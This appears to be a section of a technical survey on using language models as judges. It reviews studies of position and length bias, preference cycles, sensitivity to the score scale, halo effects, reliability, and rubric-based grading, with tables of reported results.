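A pairwise judge must read one response first, and this can affect its choice. The broadest recent evidence comes from Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The table shows each judge's position bias (how far its choices are from an even split between the two positions) and its kappa on MT-Bench, which labels answers by human preference, and JudgeBench, which labels them by objective correctness.

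| Judge | Position bias on MT-Bench | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.447 | 0.603 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.486 | 0.545 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.406 | 0.289 |

A bias of 0.192 means that one position wins about 69 percent of the time. Several judges have a bias close to zero, so pairwise comparison doesn't inevitably produce position bias. Position bias also doesn't reliably predict accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the least bias of all 21 judges but a lower kappa on JudgeBench than GPT-5.4. Llama 3.3 70B looks competitive on MT-Bench but does badly on JudgeBench, which suggests that how well a judge predicts preferences reveals little about how well it recognises correct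 answers.

An average near zero can also hide many inconsistent verdicts, because a judge may favour the first response in some pairs and the second in others. Norman and colleagues therefore counted how often swapping the order changed the verdict. The median over 16 judges was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8 to 25 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. The researchers used a single pairwise prompt and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these figures may not describe the same models in ordinary use.

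Norman and colleagues found less sign of length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and for Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.001. Yet in Tripathi and colleagues' tests, the same model reversed its verdict in 39 percent of pairwise cases after the losing response was rewritten in wordy, dense academic language. Both teams used MT-Bench responses, but they probably measured different things. A correlation with length across ordinary pairs doesn't measure how a judge reacts to such a rewrite.

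Order can affect a judge's scores even when it sees one response at a time, because the prompt often lists what each score means and the judge may favour certain positions in that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged such lists so that every score from 1 to 5 appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20 percent of the time. When scoring news summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all five almost equally often.

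Changing the order of the list changed which response ranked first on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Averaging over several random orders reduces this effect. Among the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with people about two thirds as much as averaging over ten. Absolute scoring therefore loses some of its cost advantage, because careful users need to repeat it, just as they repeat pairwise comparisons with the responses swapped.

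### Preferences that go in circles

Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several responses per prompt, in 10.8 percent of samples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. A judge choosing at random among three responses, without ties, would produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 25 percent of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a cycle, so a reward model trained on these verdicts has to treat some of them as noise.

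Some cycles can arise without any misreading. Suppose three responses have these scores:

| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Pairwise preferences can form a cycle even when a judge applies the same rule every time. Suppose three responses are rated on three qualities: X gets 3, 2 and 1, Y gets 2, 1 and 3, and Z gets 1, 3 and 2. A judge that prefers whichever response wins on more qualities will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which gives no ranking. If the judge instead gives each response a separate absolute score, the scores can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. But in this example each response's ratings add up to 6, so the totals don't rank the responses either.

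When a judge ranks more than two responses at once, its preference between any two can also depend on what else is in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had judges rank responses A and B together with a third response, then replaced the third with another. The order of A and B reversed in 7 to 17 percent of cases, depending on the judge and on where the third response appeared. The larger judge reversed the order less often.

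### Sensitivity to the scale

Absolute scores can also change with the range of numbers the judge is given, which is an arbitrary choice. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen scales, with the criteria and the rest of the prompt unchanged. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 100 and compared twelve of the scales with the remaining one, which ran from 0 to 5. Across the twelve, 14 percent of the converted scores differed from the 0-to-5 result by more than 10 points. Rounding doesn't explain differences that large, because whole-number scores on the 0-to-5 scale lie 20 points apart after conversion, and rounding to the nearest one shifts a score by at most 10 points.

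Scores also differed between familiar scales. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 on the scale from 0 to 5 and 93.3 on the scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. A developer who switched from the first scale to either of the others between two versions of a model could mistake the difference for a real decline.

Unusual score ranges had the largest effects. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge's most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80 points. On the scale from 0 to 5, its most common score was the maximum, which converts to 100. These errors seem to have arisen because the judge favoured round numbers and didn't fully adjust to where the scale ended. Telling it to give the maximum to an excellent response reduced disagreements of more than 10 points from 65 to 3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97 to 72 percent on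 Arena-Hard.

Stronger judges generally gave more consistent scores when the scoring scale changed. Kim and colleagues compared a scale from 0 to 5 with one from 0.74 to 1.48 on science and mathematics questions. The scores differed by more than 10 points in 5 percent of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus, 13 percent for GPT-5.4 and 99 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Using a single scale avoids these inconsistencies, but scores still cluster at the top. GPT-5-mini gave the maximum of 5 in 79 percent of its evaluations on the reference scale. If each response in a GRPO group of four had an independent 79 percent chance of a 5, all four would get it in about 39 percent of groups, and those groups would provide no learning signal. The real share would probably be higher, because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

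### Choosing between research proposals

The judgments discussed so far mostly concern formatting, style or questions with known answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make a harder judgment, by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The benchmark has 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

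The researchers also found the task difficult, and their preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time when they first scored the proposals alone. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The test included only proposal pairs for which one researcher reported strong confidence and gave overall scores at least two points apart on a 5-point scale. The correct answers in this pairwise test therefore came from absolute scores. The researchers initially had only 90 minutes to read about 15 proposals, so the 77 percent is an estimate of quick expert judgment rather than a ceiling.

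Changing the format barely helped. When Fable 5 scored one proposal at a time and the researchers inferred its preference from the scores, its accuracy was 58 percent, a difference of about two pairs out of 92. With a sample this small, the standard error of each figure is around 5 percentage points, and the other models' results were all statistically compatible with guessing. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the reported accuracy averages over both orders.

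Baig and colleagues also found an unintended distractor, the motivating question that each proposal answers. The judge's instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. But when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' written justifications suggested that how well they answered it drove 42 percent of the models' predictions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

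## When a judge scores several dimensions, does it measure several things?

Multi-dimensional scoring spread among AI researchers in 2023, partly because a preference or a single score couldn't show which qualities a response had or lacked. UltraFeedback, a training dataset by Cui and colleagues, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 scored every response on four qualities, with a separate prompt for each. NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset and its 2024 successor, HelpSteer2, used human raters, and HelpSteer3 later added written reasons.

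FLASK, an evaluation method from the same year, divides quality into twelve skills. The judge scores each response only on the skills most relevant to the prompt, so it doesn't have to score a poem on logical correctness. Prometheus, an open judge model trained on 100,000 evaluations written by GPT-4, scores responses on a criterion the user supplies rather than on fixed dimensions. The user also describes what each score from 1 to 5 means.

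| Dataset or judge | Who gives the scores | Dimensions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 1 to 5 |
| HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 | people | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 0 to 4 |
| FLASK | people and GPT-4 | twelve skills, such as factuality, completeness and readability | 1 to 5 |
| Prometheus | Prometheus itself | one criterion at a time, chosen by the user | 1 to 5 |

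### What separate scores promise

Separate scores can help a developer diagnose a problem, as in the pasta example. The developer can also change the weights later without collecting new judgments. If correctness counts for half and the other two qualities for a quarter each, pasta response B leads response A by 5.5 to 4.25. Separate scores also show trade-offs. If a new version of a model scores higher on verbosity but no higher on correctness, its answers have probably grown longer without becoming more accurate.

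These benefits depend on the scores measuring different qualities. If a judge forms one overall impression and gives the same score on every dimension, changing the weights has no effect.

### Telling halo from real quality

The halo effect is usually milder than that. A judge that detects a physics error in response A might lower the response's clarity score from 6 to 4, even though the error doesn't make the writing less clear.

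Even a perfect judge's sub-scores would correlate, because good writers often get both organisation and grammar right. Correlated sub-scores are therefore not enough to show halo, so researchers examine the residuals. A residual is the score a judge gave minus the score a statistical model predicts from the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the dimension.

In the table, two invented judges score four essays out of 10, first for organisation and then for grammar. To keep the example simple, each essay has the same expected score on both.

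| Essay | Expected score | Judge without halo | Its residuals | Judge with halo | Its residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 3 | +1, +1 | 3, 3 | +1, +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3, 5 | −1, +1 | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 8, 6 | +1, −1 | 8, 8 | +1, +1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8, 8 | −1, −1 | 8, 8 | −1, −1 |

The raw sub-scores correlate strongly for both judges, at 0.83 without halo and 1 with it. The residuals distinguish the judges much more clearly. When the judge without halo scores organisation too high, its grammar score is as likely to be too low as too high, so the residual correlation is zero. The judge with halo always errs in the same direction on both qualities, so the residual correlation is 1.

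Residual correlation is still indirect evidence of a halo effect, because the expected scores depend on how other raters scored the essay. If only one judge detects that an essay is copied and marks it down on every dimension, that judge's residuals will look like a halo effect even though the low scores are justified.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this method to 2,377 student essays. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies worth up to 200 points each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had graded every essay; the twelfth became unavailable partway through. Each judge scored every essay three times, giving only numbers without first writing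 out its reasons. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data. The experiment cost about $460.

The largest difference between judges was in severity. The table shows five of the twelve on the Portuguese essays.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Residual correlation between sub-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
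| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays, yet they correlated almost equally with the human scores. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave them. That makes them a weak standard for how severe a judge should be, but the gap between the two judges doesn't depend on them.

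On the English essays, the most and least severe of the eleven judges differed by 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while the two trained people differed by about 1 percent. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the judges as between the people.

With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the Portuguese essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to correct the judge's average offset. This cut the wrongly failed essays to 10 percent, but another 16 percent now passed despite a failing human score.

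A single correction works poorly if a judge is harsh on some essays and lenient on others. Compared with people, all eleven judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four English essay sets. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

Repeating the judgment made scores more stable but not more accurate. The best judge's average over three runs was closer to one trained grader's scores than the other trained grader's scores were, but only on one of the four English sets. Scores could also change a lot between versions of a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did.

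Two of the registered predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected version changes to alter severity but not agreement with people, yet agreement also changed in four of the five cases. Correcting for severity didn't change the ranking of the judges by more than chance could explain.

When judges gave the Portuguese essays a single score out of 1,000 instead of five sub-scores, their severity shifted by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Some judges became harsher and others more lenient, so there is no general rule for converting scores from one format to the other.

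### Do judges show more halo than people?

The twelve judges' residual correlations on the Portuguese essays averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli's registered comparison used the trained human graders of two English essay sets, whose average was 0.148. The judges exceeded that by 0.116, barely more than the 0.10 margin in the plan. But the judges and graders scored different essays, in different languages, on different qualities.

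Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human graders, and the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median judge had a residual correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human graders. On the other set, the median judge had 0.37 and the graders had 0.53 and 0.59. No judge had a higher residual correlation than the more halo-prone grader on either set.

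This doesn't show that people are more prone to halo than LLM judges. When Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to human scores alone, the same human graders' residual correlations were only 0.00 to 0.26. The combined analysis included eleven LLM judges and two people, so the LLM judges probably influenced the expected scores most. A person who disagreed with them about an essay as a whole would then have residuals in the same direction on every trait. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

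There is clearer evidence for a remedy, which is to score each competency in a separate call. The judges had originally given all five sub-scores in one reply. When the six cheapest judges scored the competencies separately, their median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same 125 essays, with decreases for five of the six. This test wasn't part of the registered plan. A lower correlation could also come from extra random error in each call, so it doesn't prove that the separate scores are more accurate. Separate calls also take five requests per essay instead of one.

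### How do sub-scores relate to the overall verdict?

A judge that gives sub-scores often also gives an overall verdict, and readers may assume that the sub-scores explain the verdict. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this assumption in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They asked judges to compare chatbots' answers with a baseline model's, both overall and on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The prompt didn't say how to weight the five criteria.

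The researchers then used the chatbots' average scores to correlate each dimension with the overall score. Averaged across four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

These correlations don't reveal what the judges based their verdicts on. A judge might prefer an answer for its style, or might give it a high style score because it already preferred the answer. Feuer and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by editing the answers of the top-scoring chatbot:

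| Edit to every answer | Fall in the chatbot's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact changed | 13% |
| Text made as short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

GPT-4o mini, the judge in this test, penalised an unpleasant tone far more than a factual error. However, the edit that added sarcasm affected the whole answer, while the error affected only part of it. The models also date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current judges.

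In a follow-up, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced a measure called schematic adherence. It shows how well a judge's own sub-scores predict its overall verdict. Let fᵢⱼ be the sub-score of answer i on criterion j, and oᵢ the overall verdict on that answer. A regression finds the weights β that fit the verdicts best:

oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ fᵢⱼ + εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the part of the verdict that the sub-scores can't predict. A second regression adds the square of each sub-score and the product of each pair, so it can account for a judge that gives credit for style only when the answer is also correct. R² is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that a regression explains, and schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

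Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) report in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* that the share of variation in a judge's verdicts explained by its sub-scores ranged from 10 percent for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 74 percent for GPT-4o mini. The DeepSeek judge's sub-scores are therefore a poor guide to the reasons for its verdicts.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar treat the unexplained part as implicit bias, but it has other possible causes. The judge may weight correctness more heavily for a mathematics question than for a poem, which a regression with one set of weights for all prompts can't capture. It may react to a real fault that none of the criteria cover, such as the empty hedge in pasta response B. It may also be inconsistent. A low value therefore shows that the sub-scores summarize the verdict poorly, but not whether the sub-scores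 or the verdict is wrong.

A high R² doesn't prove that the judge is valid either, because halo can make a judge look more faithful to its criteria. Suppose the invented judge with halo also gave each essay an overall score equal to its two identical sub-scores. The judge's R² would be 1, because the sub-scores would be copies of the overall impression.

### Two judges that separated their criteria

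Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Two open models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, scored the same summaries, with a separate prompt for each criterion.

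The researchers measured how far each source separated the criteria by calculating Krippendorff's alpha between every pair of criteria, treating the two as raters. A source that always gave a summary the same score on all four criteria would get an alpha of 1. The table also gives the average of the absolute values, because positive and negative values can cancel out.

| Source of the scores | Average alpha between criteria | Average ignoring signs |
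|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.06 | 0.21 |

By this measure, the judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts and more sharply than the crowd workers, but grouped them differently. The experts' scores for consistency and fluency tended to match, with an alpha of 0.43, while Gemma's had an alpha of −0.42. Alpha also falls when one criterion gets higher scores than another. Gemma gave high scores for consistency and low scores for fluency, which probably accounts for much of the negative value.

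The models' internal activity also differed by criterion. The researchers broke this activity down into features and, for each criterion, selected those active mainly on summaries the experts had rated highly or mainly on those they had rated poorly. When they did this separately on two halves of the data, the features for the same criterion overlapped by 86 percent in Gemma and 83 percent in Qwen. Features for different criteria overlapped by only 62 and 40 percent, so the judges' four scores reflected more than one general impression.

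Not every score was valid. On fluency, alpha between judge and experts was −0.38 for Gemma and −0.19 for Qwen. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86 percent of the summaries, and Gemma gave the same score as the experts only 13 percent of the time. Gemma did better at ranking the summaries, with a modest rank correlation of 0.25, so much of the problem was that it scored this one dimension too harshly. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their rubric contributed, because it penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. A developer who used Gemma's scores to find weaknesses might try to improve the summaries' fluency, which the experts considered nearly perfect.

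This study is compatible with the essay audit because Haldar and colleagues' judges scored each criterion in a separate prompt, a practice that reduced halo in the audit. Their results don't show that a judge can separate four criteria when it scores them all in one reply.

### Which dimensions are least reliable?

Some dimensions are also much harder to score reliably than others. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges each scoring prompt in its original form and in three versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They analysed the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a hidden quality θ for each text. Their measure of reliability is

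ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + mean σ²)

where Var(θ̂) is the variance of the estimated qualities across texts and σ² is the uncertainty of each estimate. By convention, a value above 0.7 is acceptable. The table shows the range across the seven judges for selected criteria. TopicalChat is a set of dialogues.

| Dataset | Criterion | Lowest and highest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | complexity | 0.77–0.89 |
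| HelpSteer2 | verbosity | 0.74–0.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | helpfulness | 0.64–0.86 |
| HelpSteer2 | correctness | 0.54–0.76 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence | 0.40–0.68 |
| SummEval | coherence | 0.84–0.94 |
| SummEval | fluency | 0.81–0.92 |
| SummEval | consistency | 0.55–0.91 |
| TopicalChat | understandability | 0.34–0.53 |

On HelpSteer2, the judges scored complexity and verbosity more reliably than correctness, which matters more to most users. Low reliability can also come from the dataset rather than the judge. Coherence, for example, has the lowest reliability on HelpSteer2 but the highest on SummEval. If nearly all the responses in a dataset are coherent, Var(θ̂) is small and ρ falls even when the judge makes few mistakes.

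Reliability also depends on the scale. Understandability, the least reliable criterion, allowed only two scores. For three other TopicalChat criteria, moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised ρ to at least 0.90 for every judge, but a 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain. Reliable scores are not necessarily valid. All seven judges scored SummEval's fluency reliably, but it was the criterion on which Haldar and colleagues' two judges disagreed most with the experts.

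Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found even larger differences between safety criteria. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each of GPT-4o mini's responses to two groups of requests. The first group had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The second had 56 requests concerning violence, crime, self-harm and similar topics. The table shows how well the judges agreed with one another in English.

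| Criterion | Advice and decisions: alpha | Advice and decisions: same label | Violence and crime: alpha | Violence and crime: same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95.5% |
| Safety | −0.04 | 73.8% | 0.60 | 92.0% |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 90.1% | 0.78 | 90.2% |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 82.2% | 0.52 | 80.6% |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 77.1% | 0.52 | 77.2% |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 85.4% | 0.03 | 53.8% |

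On the advice requests, the judges agreed about safety no more than chance would predict. They seem to have applied different definitions of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the answers unsafe and explained that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all, while other judges accepted most of them. The judges almost always gave the same label for refusal, but alpha for that label was only 0.40 because the chatbot hardly ever refused these requests, so judges would have agreed on most answers by chance.

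Agreement was highest when the judges checked for something explicit, such as a refusal to answer a violent request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments and found that the model was worse at detecting omissions. In one case it labelled a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, but labelled the English original safe. It also applied "cultural sensitivity" inconsistently, sometimes checking for local details and sometimes for stereotypes.

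The study had no human labels, so it measured agreement between judges rather than accuracy. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, likewise found that judges agreed closely on its defence score and much less on its harm score. It therefore reports reliability separately for each dimension, and it also checks the judges against human experts.

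## Is a rubric more reliable than an overall score or a comparison?

When LLM judges assessed answers for safety, they agreed most about explicit features such as a refusal. A rubric is meant to turn every quality into a similarly explicit check. Judges using rubrics rank answers more similarly than judges giving overall scores, but this agreement doesn't show that the rankings are right. In a study with practising lawyers, simple comparisons recovered the intended order of answers much better than rubrics did.

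### From criteria to a score

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, grades responses against yes-or-no criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth positive points if it describes something a good response should do, and negative points if it describes something harmful or wrong.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 39 °C and asks how much ibuprofen to give. An invented rubric in the style of HealthBench might produce these verdicts on one response:

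| Criterion | Points available | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby this young with a fever needs urgent medical care | +10 | yes | 10 |
| Says that ibuprofen isn't suitable at this age | +5 | no | 0 |
| Asks about feeding, breathing or other symptoms | +3 | yes | 3 |
| Uses words that a parent will understand | +2 | yes | 2 |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen | −8 | yes | −8 |

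The response earns 7 points. The most it could have earned is 20, the sum of the positive points, so its normalised score is 7/20, or 35 percent. Without the dose it would have scored 75 percent. The pasta rubric simply added up the points. The normalised version, with wₖ for a criterion's points and sₖ for the verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no), is

score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Dividing by the maximum makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics have different numbers of points. The score can fall below zero, as it would for a response that only gave the dose.

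In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for 649 Chinese legal questions, with points from −10 to 10. They asked their experts to test only one thing per criterion, so citing a legal provision, stating when it applies and applying it to the facts take three criteria. Three experts worked on each question in turn, and annotating 872 questions cost about $154,000, or $177 per question. Such costs give developers a strong incentive to let a language model write the criteria instead.

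### How well do judges apply the criteria?

OpenAI checked HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, on 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians labelled whether responses met these criteria, and OpenAI compared their labels with the judge's verdicts. According to *SoK*, the judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for AI research agents, reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the HealthBench judge. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, so if responses met 80 percent of the criteria, a judge that marked every criterion as met would score only 0.44.

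This result may not hold for other judges, because OpenAI refined the criteria for its own grader. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave 406 HealthBench criterion checks to three newer, inexpensive judges. When the judges assessed one criterion at a time, they matched the physicians' labels in 70 to 80 percent of cases. Fifty of the checks had labels from at least three physicians, and on these each physician matched the others about 87 percent of the time. When the judges saw all of a response's criteria at once, Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to that figure, but GPT-5.6 Luna reached only 63 percent. The comparison is uncertain because the 50 checks came from only 20 responses.

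A single judge is fairly consistent with itself. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), two verdicts by the same judge on the same medical or scientific criterion matched about 95 percent of the time. Different judges agree less. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied the same 931 criteria to reports from three research systems. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the highest-ranked one, falling to 0.31 on the most important criteria for the highest-ranked system. Part of the drop between systems may come from kappa's correction for chance, but a leaderboard needs reliable verdicts on its best systems.

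Judges can also be systematically strict or lenient when they give only yes-or-no verdicts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), LLM judges were stricter than human experts about research plans. They agreed with the experts 89 to 98 percent of the time when the experts said a plan failed a criterion, but only 22 to 49 percent when the experts said it passed. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), LLM judges were more lenient than human graders about legal answers, marking 56 to 63 percent of criteria as met, compared with 47 percent for the human graders.

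### Should a criterion allow partial credit?

*ResearchRubrics* compared yes-or-no verdicts with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. The judges' macro-F1 against human labels was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with the three-level scale. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good responses from bad ones.

However, the comparison favours the two-level scale. If labels were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would have a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three, a gap of 17 points. *SoK* also points out that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. In the baby example, a response that opens with urgent care and one that mentions it only in the last line would both get a yes.

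Splitting criteria into smaller parts doesn't always help. For law exams, *SoK* suggests a middle level of detail, with one step for each thing the student should do and a few yes-or-no requirements within each step.

### Rubrics against overall scores

In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics make rankings depend less on the judge. They collected 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese and had 16 systems respond to them. The three judges were GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI.

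GPT-5.2 wrote about 13 yes-or-no criteria for each conversation. In one format, the judge answered every item and the researchers calculated the share that each system met. In the other, the judge read a checklist as guidance but gave a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers also repeated the rubric analysis without the criteria they considered defective.

| Format | Systems with the same rank | Average rank correlation between judges | Average gap between neighbouring systems, out of 100 |
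|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 7 of 16 | 0.986 | 2.24 |
| Rubric, all criteria | 14 of 16 | 0.998 | 2.22 |
| Rubric, filtered criteria | 16 of 16 | 1.000 | 3.26 |

The second column covers the two judges that disagreed most. Even with overall scores, the rank correlation was close to 1, so most disagreements were about systems near each other in the ranking. One disagreement was over first place. Gemini 3 Flash put Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same company, first, while the other two judges chose GPT-5.2.

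A cheap judge can reproduce an expensive judge's ranking. Testing a new system with Gemini 3 Flash costs about $2.10.

### What does the filter select for?

Malaquias Junior and colleagues filtered out 35 percent of the criteria. They dropped criteria that every system passed or every system failed, and criteria on which a judge changed its verdict when asked again. They also dropped any criterion that the two highest-scoring systems failed and the lowest-scoring system passed, because they regarded it as misaligned with overall quality.

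That last rule is circular, because it removes evidence against the ranking that the rubric is supposed to test. Suppose the pasta prompt were in *Prosa*. If the two strongest systems wrote three sentences and the weakest wrote two, the filter would delete the two-sentence criterion, even though the user had asked for two sentences. *Prosa* also used the same 16 systems and three judges to choose the criteria and to measure how well the judges agreed.

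The wider gaps between systems are weak evidence that filtering improved the test. Filtering reduced the number of criteria from 12,920 to 8,408, and the gaps grew by 47 percent. Removing the same number of criteria, but only ones that every system passed or every system failed, would have widened every gap by 54 percent, because the same differences would have been divided by a smaller total.

The unfiltered result avoids these problems, and 14 of 16 is still a clear improvement on 7 of 16. But all three judges used criteria that GPT-5.2 wrote after reading three reference responses, including one of its own. GPT-5.2 then finished first in the ranking. The rubric may have replaced some of the judges' bias with bias in the criteria, which comparing judges can't reveal. Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgments to future work.

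In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics without using human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people. *CalibratedRubric* instead kept only the criteria on which several judges agreed, which raised the judges' kappa with human graders from 0.60 to 0.74 on legal answers.

One possible explanation is that clearer wording leads judges to interpret the criteria the same way, though perhaps not the way people meant them, while filtering removes the criteria that are hardest to interpret. But a filtered rubric covers less of the answer.

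Who writes the criteria also affects the result. *SoK* reports that model-written rubrics are worse than expert ones, and that agreement with people fell when a language model elaborated on human-written criteria. *PReMISE* (2026) compared several automatic ways of producing rubrics and found that none was best overall. The method with the highest agreement between judges wasn't the best at identifying preferred responses.

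### Does the choice of judge still matter?

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, as graders of answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, while differences in the judges' general severity explained only 0.2 percent. Larger models from the same two companies gave almost the same scores.

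Lin uses "rubric" to include the official answer, and a further experiment on twelve of the questions suggests that this answer did most of the work:

| What the judge received | Reliability (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Criteria and, where available, the official answer | 0.880 |
| No criteria, but any official answer | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the judges. When the judges had neither criteria nor an official answer, their scores also rose by 7 percent of full marks.

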